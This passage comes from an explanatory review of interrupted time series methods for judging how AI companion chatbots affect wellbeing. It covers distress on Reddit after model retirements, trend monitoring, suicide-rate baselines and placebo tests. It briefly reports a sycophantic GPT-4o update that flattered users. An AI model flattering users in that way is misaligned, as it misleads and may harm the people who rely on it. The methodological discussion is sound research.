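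At least some of the distress seems to have been brief. After the initial jump, the odds of stressed expression fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the old trend. At that pace the rise would disappear after 15 days, when the data end, but the interval for this decline also includes zero.

### Which disruptions were worse?

Do and colleagues rated every event as high or low on four risk factors: whether it took away something the relationship depended on, whether it affected an especially vulnerable group, whether the company failed to give adequate warning, and whether the company failed to offer practical help with the change. They rated the sycophantic GPT-4o update low on the first factor because people could still talk to the same model, but rated the later removal of GPT-4o high.

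The first factor, whether an event took away something the relationship depended on, mattered most. When it did, the immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% higher than for other events (interval 10% to 91%). For loneliness, the difference was 35% (3% to 77%). Practical help, such as a way to export old conversations or temporary access to the old model, also seemed to matter. Where companies offered none, the immediate change in the odds of lonely expression was 49% higher (7% to 108%), though this difference shrank by nearly 4% a day and would have disappeared within about ten days.

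These comparisons rest on few events. Only eight of the original 30 rated low on the first factor, and only eight came with practical help, so the 19 events the researchers analysed include at most eight of either kind. Companies that offer help may also differ in other ways, for example by still having enough money to close a service in an orderly way. Oddly, grief language was more positive after the events that did most to break the relationship, perhaps because people wrote fond farewells, but this interval also includes zero.

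Vulnerable groups showed no distinct response that met the standard. There were few relevant events, so this is weak evidence that children or people with mental illness cope as well as anyone else.

### Why the average may be too high

How the events were selected matters more than any detail of the statistical model. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access altogether or there was a documented negative reaction to it. This was sensible because companies update their models constantly and most updates disturb nobody. But it means that changes users accepted or welcomed were unlikely to be included, so the average rise in distress describes changes that had visibly upset people. The average across all changes to companions is probably smaller, and the researchers acknowledge that their collection may overrepresent controversial events.

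A controversy also changes who posts. Dai and colleagues counted about 700 posts a day on r/ChatGPT in the week after GPT-5's release, compared with a three-year average of 125. If the newcomers are angrier than the regulars, the share of distressed posts goes up.

The software's errors are a further complication. Suppose 2 in 100 posts truly express suicidal thinking and the software correctly classifies 90% of posts of either kind. It would flag about 12 in 100, and about 10 of those would be false alarms. A steady rate of false alarms has little effect on a before-and-after comparison, but the rate may change when people protest that a company has "killed" their companion, because they use words that also appear in posts about suicide.

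Choosing the date of the interruption is also a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying users because of the backlash. A model with one starting date per event can't separate the reaction to the loss from the reaction to the restoration. Do and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. They also note that they measured what communities expressed in public, not individuals' mental health.

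A smaller study of the same event, *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), found something similar in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a community of people with AI partners. It analysed 41,867 posts and comments, with the release of GPT-5 as the interruption, and scored the words for how pleasant they were and how much control they conveyed. Both scores had been rising slowly before the release and declined afterwards, with only a small immediate change. The mood therefore seems to have worsened gradually, whereas Do and colleagues found a sudden jump in distress.

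This result is less secure because the model has no control series and the sample may have changed over time. In late 2025 Lee and colleagues requested up to 1,000 of the forum's highest-scoring posts and up to 1,000 of its newest, then added others by the same users. The newest posts would mostly date from after the release, so the earlier months would depend more on high-scoring posts. If high-scoring posts tend to be more cheerful, the average would fall without any change in the community's mood.

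### Losing a companion is not the reverse of gaining one

Do and colleagues use a baseline of 90 days in which people already had the AI companion, so the expected path describes what would have happened if the companion had stayed unchanged. Even a perfect estimate from this study would not show whether AI companions are good or bad for people. For that, researchers would need an expected path for people who never had a companion.

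The two effects can differ in size and even in direction. The invented figures below show average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for two groups of users.

| | Before the companion | With it | Two weeks after losing it | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion helped | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| The companion harmed | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

In both groups, satisfaction drops by 0.7 points when people lose the companion. A study that starts 90 days before the loss and stops 14 days after it would find the same harm from withdrawal in both, even though the companion had raised satisfaction by half a point in the first group and lowered it by half a point in the second. A drop after withdrawal therefore doesn't show that the companion was good for people, just as the irritability and anxiety that smokers often feel for weeks after quitting don't show that smoking was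 good for them.

Some people valued what they lost. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, of whom five described their companion as a place free from judgement and two said it had made them less lonely. Others in the study preferred the new model because it flattered them less. These accounts help to explain the grief, but people can value something that is bad for them. The participants had also all been in a close relationship with a chatbot for months.

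The circumstances of a withdrawal also matter. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up chatbots for two weeks became slightly less lonely, while Do and colleagues found that Reddit users expressed more loneliness after the disruptions that did most to break a relationship with a chatbot. These results are compatible, because Zhao's participants had volunteered for a break and knew they would get the chatbot back. Many of the Reddit users had lost a particular companion at a time a company chose, with no prospect of its return.

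The disruption study supports advice on how to withdraw a companion once people depend on it. A company that must remove a model has some reason to expect distress in the first days, and offering temporary access or a way to keep old conversations is a small burden compared with the possible harm. To judge whether the company should have released the companion in the first place, researchers need data on what happens when companions are introduced.

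### What changed after GPT-4o arrived?

Dai and colleagues did study introductions, but they measured what people write about, not how they feel. They analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, from the day after ChatGPT's launch to the end of November 2025. To avoid choosing themes in advance, they used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text with a few entries from a long list of recurring themes. It found 128. They removed 42 that were too vague, too rare or mainly about images and product releases, then used a language model to judge which posts contained each of the remaining 86.

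Two themes stood out. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feeling attached to a chatbot, or treating it as company, rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to rise around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The posts came mostly from different people with different concerns, as only 364 belonged to both themes, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship.

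To date the changes, the researchers fitted each theme's share of posts with a line that could bend on any of twelve dates:

share(t) = b0 + g1·max(0, t − T1) + g2·max(0, t − T2) + … + g12·max(0, t − T12)

T1 to T12 are the dates of major OpenAI releases. Each max term is zero until its date and then counts the days since, so each g is the change in slope at that release. The procedure keeps only the slope changes that noticeably improve the fit. The researchers repeated it on 100 random resamples of the posts and accepted a date if the procedure selected it in at least half of them.

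Dai and colleagues call this a simplified interrupted time series and say that they make no formal causal claim. Their equation omits three things that a full analysis would include: sudden jumps, a control series, and a slope before the first release date. They leave out the slope because they assume that a theme's share would have stayed roughly constant without any impact. If interest in AI therapy had been growing steadily for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, the equation could describe that growth only as a response to the releases.

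The match with GPT-4o is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the bends can fall only on the twelve dates. The dates on either side of GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 are 10 January, when OpenAI opened a store for customised chatbots, and 30 July, when it released a more natural voice mode. A rise that began at any time from mid-March to late June would therefore be closest to 13 May. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in April 2024, which could plausibly make people more attached to it, but that date is not among the twelve. Resampling the posts does not test whether the rise began on a date outside the list, because every resample uses the same twelve dates. The evidence shows that emotional posts began to rise sharply in the spring or summer of 2024, and GPT-4o is a plausible cause.

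### More posts do not mean more use, or more harm

The share of posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% over the same three years. People presumably still used ChatGPT to write code, but Dai and colleagues suggest that this had become too ordinary to post about, or that the discussion had moved to more specialised forums. Novelty and strong feelings both make an experience seem more worth posting about. So the rise in emotional posts could reflect more emotional use, more intense experiences among the same number of users, or a growing willingness to talk about such use.

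Posts about ChatGPT may poorly reflect how people use it. In a 2025 OpenAI analysis that Dai and colleagues cite, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 406 of 1,332 posts with complaints about the change, or 30%, involved emotional engagement. This may be because emotional use matters a great deal to the people concerned, or because those people are more likely to post.

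A post about therapy isn't a sign of harm either. One in five posts about emotional support also told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with fewer than one in 50 of all posts. ChatGPT may have helped these writers, or they may have been improving anyway. The themes record what people use the chatbot for and what they think of it, but an interrupted time series of wellbeing would need a measure of wellbeing itself.

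### Could anyone have noticed sooner?

Morrin and colleagues, who analysed the 185 accounts of harm, call for surveillance that follows people over time and relates any harm to model deployments and updates. Dai and colleagues built a system that does part of this. PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) monitors a forum as new posts arrive instead of looking back over several years.

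PuLSE starts with a list of themes learned from early posts, here 64 themes from the first 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. It then runs two kinds of test every day. One checks whether the list still describes new posts well. If it doesn't, the system learns a new list from everything posted so far, which happened in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The other checks whether a theme the analysts chose is now clearly more common than before. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 5% above the theme's past average.

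An ordinary test with a 10% risk of a false alarm carries that risk each time someone runs it, so running it daily for hundreds of days makes a false alarm almost certain. PuLSE avoids this with a method that resembles betting. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets each day that the theme's share will be above the limit. The stake grows when the share is above the limit and shrinks when it is below, and PuLSE sends an alert when the stake passes 10. If the theme has not really grown, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

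Suppose a theme used to appear in 10% of posts, which sets the limit at 10.5%, and now appears in 15%. At the largest bet the method allows, the stake grows by 4.5% a day (15 minus 10.5) and triggers the alert after 53 days, when it passes 10. If the analysts watch three themes and want the same overall risk of a false alarm, each stake has to reach 30, which takes 78 days.

For the theme of relying on AI as a therapist or confidant, with monitoring that began on the day of GPT-4o's release, the alert dates were:

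| Themes monitored at once | Date of alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 October 2024 |
| 3 | 29 October 2024 |
| 10 | 13 November 2024 |
| 64 | 16 December 2024 |

Even the latest of these came four months before the sycophantic update of April 2025 drew wide public attention to the problem. OpenAI was already partly aware of it, since the safety document it published for GPT-4o in August 2024 had a short section on emotional reliance. But that section described what might happen, based on a few observations, while the alert would have shown that something was growing.

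The October date benefits from hindsight, because Dai and colleagues chose the theme by hand after emotional reliance was widely known to be an issue. The result also depended on which list of themes the system used. The list from March 2023 already included ChatGPT as a therapist, but tests based on it never raised an alert, probably because its description of the theme matched later posts poorly. On the list from September 2023, the closest theme was medical and psychological advice, and monitoring from that month would have produced an alert on 19 December 2024 at the earliest. The theme on that list that would have triggered an alert in October was gratitude towards ChatGPT, which few analysts would have taken as a warning.

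## When does a forecast from pre-launch data stop being a fair comparison?

Do and colleagues forecast distress on Reddit only 14 days past each disruption. To estimate ChatGPT's effect on a whole country, researchers have to forecast years past November 2022. Over that span, the possibility that the old trend would have ended even without ChatGPT becomes a greater danger than random scatter. Such a change would violate what *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs* (Miratrix, 2020) calls the core assumption of the method.

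### Why forecasts miss by more than their margins

Take the invented country again, where 48 monthly surveys put depression on a line that rises by 0.02 points a month, with a scatter of 0.4 points around it. If the monthly errors are independent, the standard error of the forecast for a single month is:

0.4 × √(1 + 1/48 + d²/9,212)

Here d is the distance in months from the middle of the baseline. Twelve months after the baseline ends, d is 35.5 and the square root is 1.08. After 36 months, d is 59.5 and the square root is 1.19. By this formula, a forecast three years ahead is only about 10% less precise than one made a year ahead. The formula assumes that the line continues, so the only error that grows with distance is the small one in the estimated slope.

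If instead the underlying level drifts by 0.1 points in a typical month, as in the earlier Bayesian example, the forecast's error grows with the square root of the time elapsed. If the old rise of 0.02 points a month stops at launch for a reason unrelated to the chatbot, the forecast is off by another 0.02 points every month, so its error grows in proportion to the time elapsed.

| Months ahead | Standard error by the formula | Typical added error if the level drifts | Added error if the rise stops |
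|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 36 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Scatter can hide these added errors in any one month. Averaging 12 months shrinks the scatter to about 0.12 points but leaves most of the added error, so the analyst gets a precise but biased estimate.

The errors in the drift column are slightly too small because they are calculated as if the average monthly rise were known. If the analyst estimates that rise from T months of data, the error after h months is the monthly drift times √(h(1 + h/T)), according to the textbook chapter *Prediction intervals*. With 48 months of data, the error is 0.39 points after one year and 0.79 after three.

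*An inappropriate prediction interval* (1990) warns that multiplying an interval by the square root of the horizon is correct only for a random walk, a series that moves by an independent random step each period. The analyst has to decide whether the series is a random walk, and 48 months of noisy data are often not enough to tell. For example, a monthly drift of 0.1 points is hard to detect when the scatter is 0.4 points.

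Forecasters have known for decades that their intervals are too narrow. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) attributes this to forecasts often being less accurate than the model's fit to past data suggests. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a blog post by a forecasting researcher, lists four sources of error: random scatter, parameter estimates, the choice of model, and possible changes in the process that produced the data. The margins in the depression example allow for only the first two. When the researcher tested one common family of models on data not used to fit them, intervals that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%.

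### The US suicide rate from three baselines

The yearly US suicide rate shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. According to official figures in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025), the age-adjusted rate rose from 10.8 deaths per 100,000 people in 2003 to 14.2 in 2018. It was 13.9 in 2019, 13.5 in 2020, 14.1 in 2021, 14.2 in 2022 and 14.1 in 2023. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 13.7 for 2024, a statistically significant fall from 2023.

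An analyst who wanted to know whether 13.7 was higher or lower than expected could defend at least three baselines. The years 2003–2018 are long, steady and free of the pandemic. The years 2018–2022 begin where Garnett and Zehner's own trend analysis found that the significant rise had ended. The years 2020–2022 are the closest to ChatGPT's launch. A straight line through each gives these forecasts for 2024:

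| Baseline | Slope per year | Forecast for 2024 | 95% range | Observed minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2018 | +0.23 | 15.4 | 14.9 to 15.9 | −1.7 |
| 2018–2022 | +0.02 | 14.1 | 12.3 to 15.9 | −0.4 |
| 2020–2022 | +0.35 | 15.0 | 8.7 to 21.2 | −1.3 |

In 2024, one point on this scale was roughly 3,600 deaths. The apparent effect of everything that changed after the baseline therefore ranges from about 1,300 to about 6,000 fewer deaths in the year, depending only on which years the analyst used to fit the line.

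The forecast from the 2003–2018 line is the most precise of the three but the least believable. It puts the observed rate about eight standard errors below expectation, but the same line was already 1.0 too high in 2020 and 0.7 too high in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. The long rise had stopped before any chatbot could have affected it. The forecast's range is narrow because the rate followed a straight line closely until 2018, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that this trend would end.

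The 2018–2022 baseline is more sensible, but its range is too wide to detect much. If that range is right, the rate without chatbots could have been anywhere from 12.3 to 15.9. The data would then be compatible with chatbots having caused about 5,000 deaths in 2024 or having prevented nearly 8,000. The 2020–2022 baseline has only three points, which are barely enough to calculate a range.

All three figures fall below their forecasts, but even the direction of the gap can depend on which years the forecast uses. An analyst might reasonably leave out 2022 because its final month came after the launch. The forecast for 2024, based on 2018–2021, is then 13.6, and the actual figure is 0.1 above it instead of below. Garnett and Zehner similarly warn that their trends may differ from those in earlier reports that start or end in a different year.

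Provisional figures for 2025 are inconclusive. Ahmad and colleagues, using records received by 10 May 2026, counted 48,789 suicides, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reported nearly 250 more deaths than in 2024. Ahmad and colleagues give no suicide rate for 2025, and their population estimates use a different census base from the 2024 estimates, which makes the two years' rates harder to compare. Because the counts are so similar, the rate is probably still close to 13.7. The 2020–2022 line has climbed to 15.3, so the gap between the line and the rate has widened from 1.3 to about 1.6, although the number of suicides hardly changed.

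The fall in the suicide rate does not show whether chatbots caused harm or saved lives, because the rate might have fallen further without them, or not at all. Experts whom Stobbe (2025) interviewed for *US suicide rate fell in 2024 after hovering at high level* could not say exactly why it fell, and one of them, the Columbia University researcher Katherine Keyes, said it might be a blip. The experts suggested possible causes, including screening programmes in large health systems and the 988 crisis line, which launched four months before ChatGPT.

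Someone could pick out parts of the 2024 suicide data to credit chatbots or to blame them. For example, Stobbe reports that the fall was concentrated among people in their late twenties and early thirties, and someone who wanted to credit chatbots could point out that their users are young. KFF found that firearm suicides reached a record in 2024 while suicides by other means fell. The small change in the total is the net result of these opposite movements, so a straight line fitted to the total describes neither of them.

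### The pandemic in the baseline

A four-year monthly baseline ending in November 2022 begins in December 2018, and 33 of its 48 months fall in the pandemic period, from March 2020 onward. In an eight-year baseline, those 33 months still make up about a third of the data, and they come at the end, where they have the most influence on the forecast.

An invented example shows why a disruption's position in the baseline matters. Suppose depression scores are flat, except that a disruption raises them by one point for 12 months, after which they return to their earlier level. A chatbot launches after month 48 and has no effect. The analyst fits a straight line to the baseline without allowing for the disruption, then averages the gap between the observed scores and the line over the year after launch.

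| When the disruption happened | Slope of the fitted line (points per month) | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First year of the baseline | −0.023 | +0.45 points |
| Middle 12 months | 0 | −0.25 points |
| Last year of the baseline | +0.023 | −0.95 points |

A temporary rise in depression early in the pre-launch period tilts the forecast down, so the return to normal looks like harm. A rise late in the period tilts the forecast up, which makes a harmless chatbot appear to have reduced depression substantially. A temporary fall in depression would have the opposite effects.

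The pandemic did not push every measure the same way. Suicides dipped in 2020, which makes the 2020–2022 trend line rise too steeply. Teenagers' emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts were high in 2021, which makes their trend line fall too fast. If two researchers each studied one of these outcomes, using the same method and similar dates, one could report that chatbots had prevented deaths and the other that they had caused attempts.

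The pandemic's effects did not all end on one date. Some may have faded by 2022, others may still have been fading in 2024, and a few, such as working from home, may be permanent. Each possibility implies a different forecast of wellbeing without chatbots, and researchers cannot tell from pre-launch data which is right because the relevant months come after launch.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest fix is to drop the disrupted months. In the yearly suicide data, dropping 2020 and 2021 barely changes the forecast for 2024. A line fitted to 2003–2022 forecasts 14.9 with those years and 15.1 without them. With a 2018–2022 baseline, dropping them moves the forecast from 14.1 to 14.2. The forecast depends far more here on when the baseline starts than on whether it includes the worst of the pandemic.

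A short monthly series loses much more precision. Removing everything from March 2020 onwards would leave the depression survey with only 15 of the 48 months and widen the margin on the first-year average from 0.35 to 2.2 points. Adding 33 earlier months would restore the sample size and bring the margin down to 0.57. But the forecast would then have to cross almost three years of missing data to reach the launch, and the margin would still be valid only if the line from before 2020 continued throughout.

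Another option is to keep all the data and add covariates, which are further variables that help to explain the outcome. The simplest is a marker that is 1 in the pandemic years and 0 in the others. Adding a marker for 2020–2022 to a line fitted through 2003–2022 puts the suicide rate in those years 0.7 below the line. The forecast for 2024 is then 14.6 if the analyst sets the marker to 1, and 15.3 if they set it to 0. Although the marker describes the pandemic years accurately, the analyst still has to guess how much of their effect lasted.

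A measured covariate, such as unemployment, avoids that guess because it has values for 2024. However, *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026), a paper on forecasting without a comparison group, states that the event being studied must not affect the covariates. Calendar months always meet this condition, but unemployment may not. If chatbots put some people out of work and those people became depressed, adjusting for unemployment would hide part of the harm the study was meant to find.

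The last remedy is to drop the assumption of a straight line. Cho uses Gaussian process regression, which starts from a rule about how closely the outcome in one month should resemble outcomes in other months, such as nearby months or those in the same season. Many smooth curves satisfy this rule, and the method gives more weight to those that pass close to the baseline observations. These curves spread apart after the data end, and the width of the spread gives the forecast interval. A segmented regression fits one curve and calculates its interval as if that curve were known to have the right shape.

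Cho tested the approach on simulated monthly series with baselines of 1 to 10 years, forecasting 12 months ahead. The Gaussian process intervals contained the true path at least 95% of the time, while those from a segmented regression contained it much less often. Google's Bayesian structural model did well at some baseline lengths and poorly at others. However, the simulated series were smooth and included no disruption like a pandemic.

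A more flexible rule makes the forecast less precise, because every extra curve it allows can only widen the interval. Analysts also have to choose the rule. With the most common one, forecasts drift back to the series' average and the interval eventually stops growing, so Cho adds a component for long-run trends. Cho acknowledges that analysts cannot tell from the data how far the true path might bend after the baseline.

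Such a choice can change the conclusion for the suicide series, even in a very simple flexible model. If the level drifts with no overall direction, the best forecast for 2024 is the last baseline value, 14.2. Yearly changes since 2003 have typically been about 0.3, which gives a 95% range of 13.4 to 15.0. If it drifts around a steady rise equal to the average yearly change since 2003, the forecast is 14.6, with a range of 13.8 to 15.3. The observed 13.7 lies inside the first range and just outside the second. A reader shown only one of these models would not learn that the conclusion depends on whether the 2003–2018 rise was still under way in 2022.

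### Placebo launch dates

Analysts can measure forecast error directly by testing the forecast at placebo launch dates, which are false dates set before the real launch. *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data* (2018) traces a version of this test to work by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller in 2010. Repeating the test at many false dates, and forecasting as far ahead each time as in the real study, shows how large the errors usually are, regardless of the figure the formula gives.

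Cho applied the test to monthly background checks for handgun purchases in the United States, where the real event was a Supreme Court ruling in 2008. With a segmented regression, 58% to 67% of the placebo dates showed a significant effect, when only about 5% should have. With the Gaussian process, none did. The regression failed even though these forecasts reached only one month ahead, the easiest distance to forecast.

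The suicide series is long enough for a small version of the test. Like the 2018–2022 baseline for 2024, each baseline covers five years and ends two years before the forecast year. This allows forecasts for 14 earlier years, from 2009 (using 2003–2007) to 2022 (using 2016–2020). The forecasts for 2009 to 2018 missed by 0.19 on average and never by more than 0.4. Those for 2019 to 2022 missed by 0.7, 1.3, 0.4 and 0.4.

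Three of the 14 outcomes fell outside their 95% ranges, though rounding in the published rates could explain one of them. The ranges therefore contained 79% of outcomes, in the middle of the 71% to 87% that the forecasting researcher found with other data.

The real gap for 2024, 0.36 before rounding, was smaller than five of the 14 placebo gaps. On this evidence, nothing unusual happened to the suicide rate in 2024. The gap would have had to exceed 1.3 points, or nearly 5,000 deaths, to be larger than every placebo gap, so a harm of up to roughly that size could go unnoticed in these data.

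Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, especially if the analyst tries only one date. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) moved its event to one randomly chosen earlier date, found no effect, and took this as confirmation that the method does not produce spurious effects. But a method as unreliable as Cho's segmented regression would pass a single-date test more than a third of the time.

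When a study uses several placebo dates, the number of placebos limits how strong the evidence can be. If the real gap is larger than 14 placebo gaps, it ranks first of 15, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) combined seven placebo dates with six comparison areas, and the smallest probability it could have reported was also about 7%. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because placebo dates close together, such as the San Juan study's seven consecutive quarters, share most of their data. Monthly data would give a chatbot study many more placebo dates, but far fewer independent tests than the number of dates suggests.

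Analysts also have to judge which placebo dates resemble the period after the real launch. Only one of the ten placebo gaps for 2009–2018 exceeds the 2024 gap in the suicide rate (0.36), but all four for 2019–2022 do. Whether the 2024 gap is surprising therefore depends on whether the years after 2022 were more like the steady earlier period or the unsettled later one.

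## What date marks the start when a chatbot spreads gradually?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but almost nobody used it that day, so a country's wellbeing was unlikely to change straight away. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion. The figures in between come from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Dataconomy's *ChatGPT reaches 800M weekly active users* (2025) and CTV News.

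| Date | Weekly users (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 |
| January 2024 | 140 |
| January 2025 | 300 |
| March 2025 | 500 |
| August 2025 | almost 700 |
| October 2025 | 800 |
| December 2025 | about 850 |
| February 2026 | 900 |
| September 2026 | 1,200 |

Three-quarters of this growth came after January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Lopez Bernal and colleagues accept that an intervention may be introduced gradually, provided that the rollout period is well defined. ChatGPT's rollout period is not yet well defined because it has not ended.

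### Gradual harm looks like a change of trend

Suppose a chatbot harms a fixed proportion of the people who use it. The share of adults with depression in month t is then:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + h·A(t) + e(t)

A(t) is the percentage of adults who use the chatbot, and h is the rise in depression for each extra percentage point of users. If adoption grows by a steady k points a month from the launch in month T, then A(t) is zero before the launch and k·(t − T) after it. Putting that into the equation gives:

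Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + h·k·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t)

This is the segmented regression from earlier, with no level change (b2 = 0) and a slope change of b3 = h·k, so the harm makes the line steeper without causing a jump on any date.

In the invented country, depression was already rising by 0.02 points a month. If adoption grows by one point a month and the chatbot causes two extra cases of depression per 100 users, so that h is 0.02, depression will rise by 0.04 points a month. But the line would look the same if rising rents added 0.02 points a month from about the same time, or if the old trend sped up by that amount. The regression estimates the change in slope but can't distinguish between these causes.

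The effect is also smallest when the forecast is most reliable. In the first year the gap averages 0.11 points, well inside the margin of 0.35. It doesn't exceed the margin until the third year, when it averages 0.59 points against a margin of 0.51 (assuming independent errors). By then the analyst is relying on a trend that ended more than two years earlier.

Moving the start to a later date, such as the month when half of the present users had joined, doesn't help. Depression would already have begun to rise faster by then, so the baseline would include some of the harm. A regression can find a slope change at many false dates as well as at the true one, because the trend is steeper later than earlier.

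### Replacing the switch with the adoption curve

If adoption grows steadily, replacing the before-and-after switch in the regression with adoption figures, so as to estimate h directly, doesn't help. Adoption then equals k times the number of months since launch, so the fitted line is the same and h is the old slope change divided by k. The result looks more causal because it is in cases per user, even though the evidence is the same.

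Real adoption has been uneven, but only slightly. If depression rose fastest in the months when adoption rose fastest, rents would be a less convincing explanation, but with so little variation in the pace of adoption, this is hard to check. Joining the figures in the table with straight lines gives a monthly curve for the 46 months after launch, and a single straight line accounts for about 92% of that curve's variation.

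Suppose adoption in the invented country follows this curve and reaches 50% of adults. An analyst who assumes that nothing else changed the old trend after 2022 can estimate the harm to within about 1 case per 100 users. If the model also allows the level and the trend to have changed at launch for other reasons, the margin grows to 2.6 cases. A true harm of two cases per 100 users would be detectable in the first analysis but indistinguishable from noise in the second.

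The adoption curve is uncertain too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that weekly users of all chatbots in the United States rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, by scaling up ChatGPT's user counts according to its share of web traffic. The December 2025 figure is about 70% of the population, well above the 52% in the survey that Mills Rodrigo cites, probably in part because it double-counts people who use two chatbots.

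A count of users also doesn't measure how much they use the product. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The number of households using it grew about 2.3-fold, and those households used it about 1.3 times as often. If harm depends on heavy use, exposure grew faster than the number of users. If harm depends on emotional use, exposure may have started to rise in 2024, when posts about therapy and companionship became more common on r/ChatGPT.

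Policy researchers have used curves like these for shorter transitions. *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed monthly births at five Ethiopian health centres, where the government made delivery free in July 2013. Staff still needed training and equipment, and women needed time to hear about the policy. An ordinary segmented regression estimated an immediate rise of 53 births a month, followed by a further rise of 1.43 each month (95% interval 0.66 to 2.19). A model that spread the policy's effect evenly over eight months estimated a phased rise of 86 births and a further monthly rise of only 0.18 (−0.64 to 0.99), because it no longer counted the slow start as part of the lasting trend.

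But the new estimate depends on the assumed length of the transition. Zhang and colleagues tried lengths of up to ten months and several shapes of curve. The longer the transition they assumed, the smaller the lasting trend became, and some combinations of length and shape made it negative. The Ethiopian data at least included two years after any plausible transition had ended, so researchers could check whether births were still rising, but there is no such period for ChatGPT.

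### Harm that arrives late, or early

People may use a chatbot for some time before it harms them. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that risk often builds up over long conversations. They describe users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and cite some publicly reported cases in which the conversations had gone on for months.

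If harm appears L months after people start using the chatbot, the term h·A(t) becomes h·A(t − L). If adoption is steady, this just moves the bend in the line L months later. Analysts who don't know the delay can't be sure how large the harm is. For example, depression would be 0.72 percentage points above the old trend 36 months after launch if the chatbot caused two extra cases per 100 users with no delay, or three per 100 users with a one-year delay. Over those 36 months, the yearly averages in the two cases never differ by more than 0.2 points.

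For outcomes with long and variable delays, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest measuring an intermediate step. A smoking ban may take decades to affect lung cancer, but researchers can soon see whether fewer people smoke. For chatbots, researchers might measure sleep or time spent with other people, since Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues note that disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact may come before a more serious decline.

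Effects can also begin before the official date, as when alprazolam prescribing in Australia fell early. If users are upset during the month before a company retires a companion chatbot, including those weeks in the baseline raises the level of distress expected afterward and hides part of the effect. *Impact of pharmaceutical policy interventions on utilization of antipsychotic medicines*, a study of Finland and Portugal, excludes the four months before each policy began for this reason. The results were similar when those months were included.

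When people get access in stages, the analyst can give the variable that marks the rollout a value between 0 and 1, equal to the share of people who have access. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* (Taljaard, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) describes two other options, fitting a separate line to the phase-in period or leaving that period out. Both work when the phase-in lasts a few months, but leaving out ChatGPT's phase-in would remove all the data since its launch.

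### Many launches in one series

A chatbot user in 2026 has experienced dozens of releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. Rival companies were also releasing models on their own schedules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* puts OpenAI's share of chatbot users at about 80% early in 2024 and 60% by the end of 2025, so an OpenAI release date marks a change for a shrinking share of users.

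One response is to give every event its own switch. *Impact of phased COVID-19 vaccine rollout on anxiety and depression* (Zhai, Fan and colleagues, 2024) did this with survey data from 1.6 million American adults between January 2019 and February 2023. The outcome was the weekly share of people who said their mental health had been poor on at least 15 of the past 30 days. A single ARIMA model had 11 switches, eight for stages of the vaccine rollout and three for other pandemic events. Each switch came on four weeks after its event, to give people time to respond and the survey's 30-day question time to pick up the response.

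Three of the eight vaccine stages were followed by a statistically significant fall in poor mental health:

| Who became eligible | Date | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers and childcare workers | March 2021 | −0.93 (−1.81 to −0.04) |
| All adults, for a booster | November 2021 | −1.28 (−2.32 to −0.24) |
| Children aged 6 months to 5 years | June 2022 | −0.89 (−1.56 to −0.22) |

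The first of these was no longer significant when the researchers tried other delays and another cut-off for poor mental health. The other two generally remained significant.

Some stages were too close together to separate. All Americans aged 16 and over became eligible on 19 April 2021, and those aged 12 to 15 followed on 10 May. The model counts the April stage from 17 May, but people interviewed that day were describing a month that already included a week of the next stage. Taljaard and colleagues warn that a model with several interruptions needs enough observations between them, and these two stages are three weeks apart. Both estimates are negative, but their margins of error are more than 1.2 points either way.

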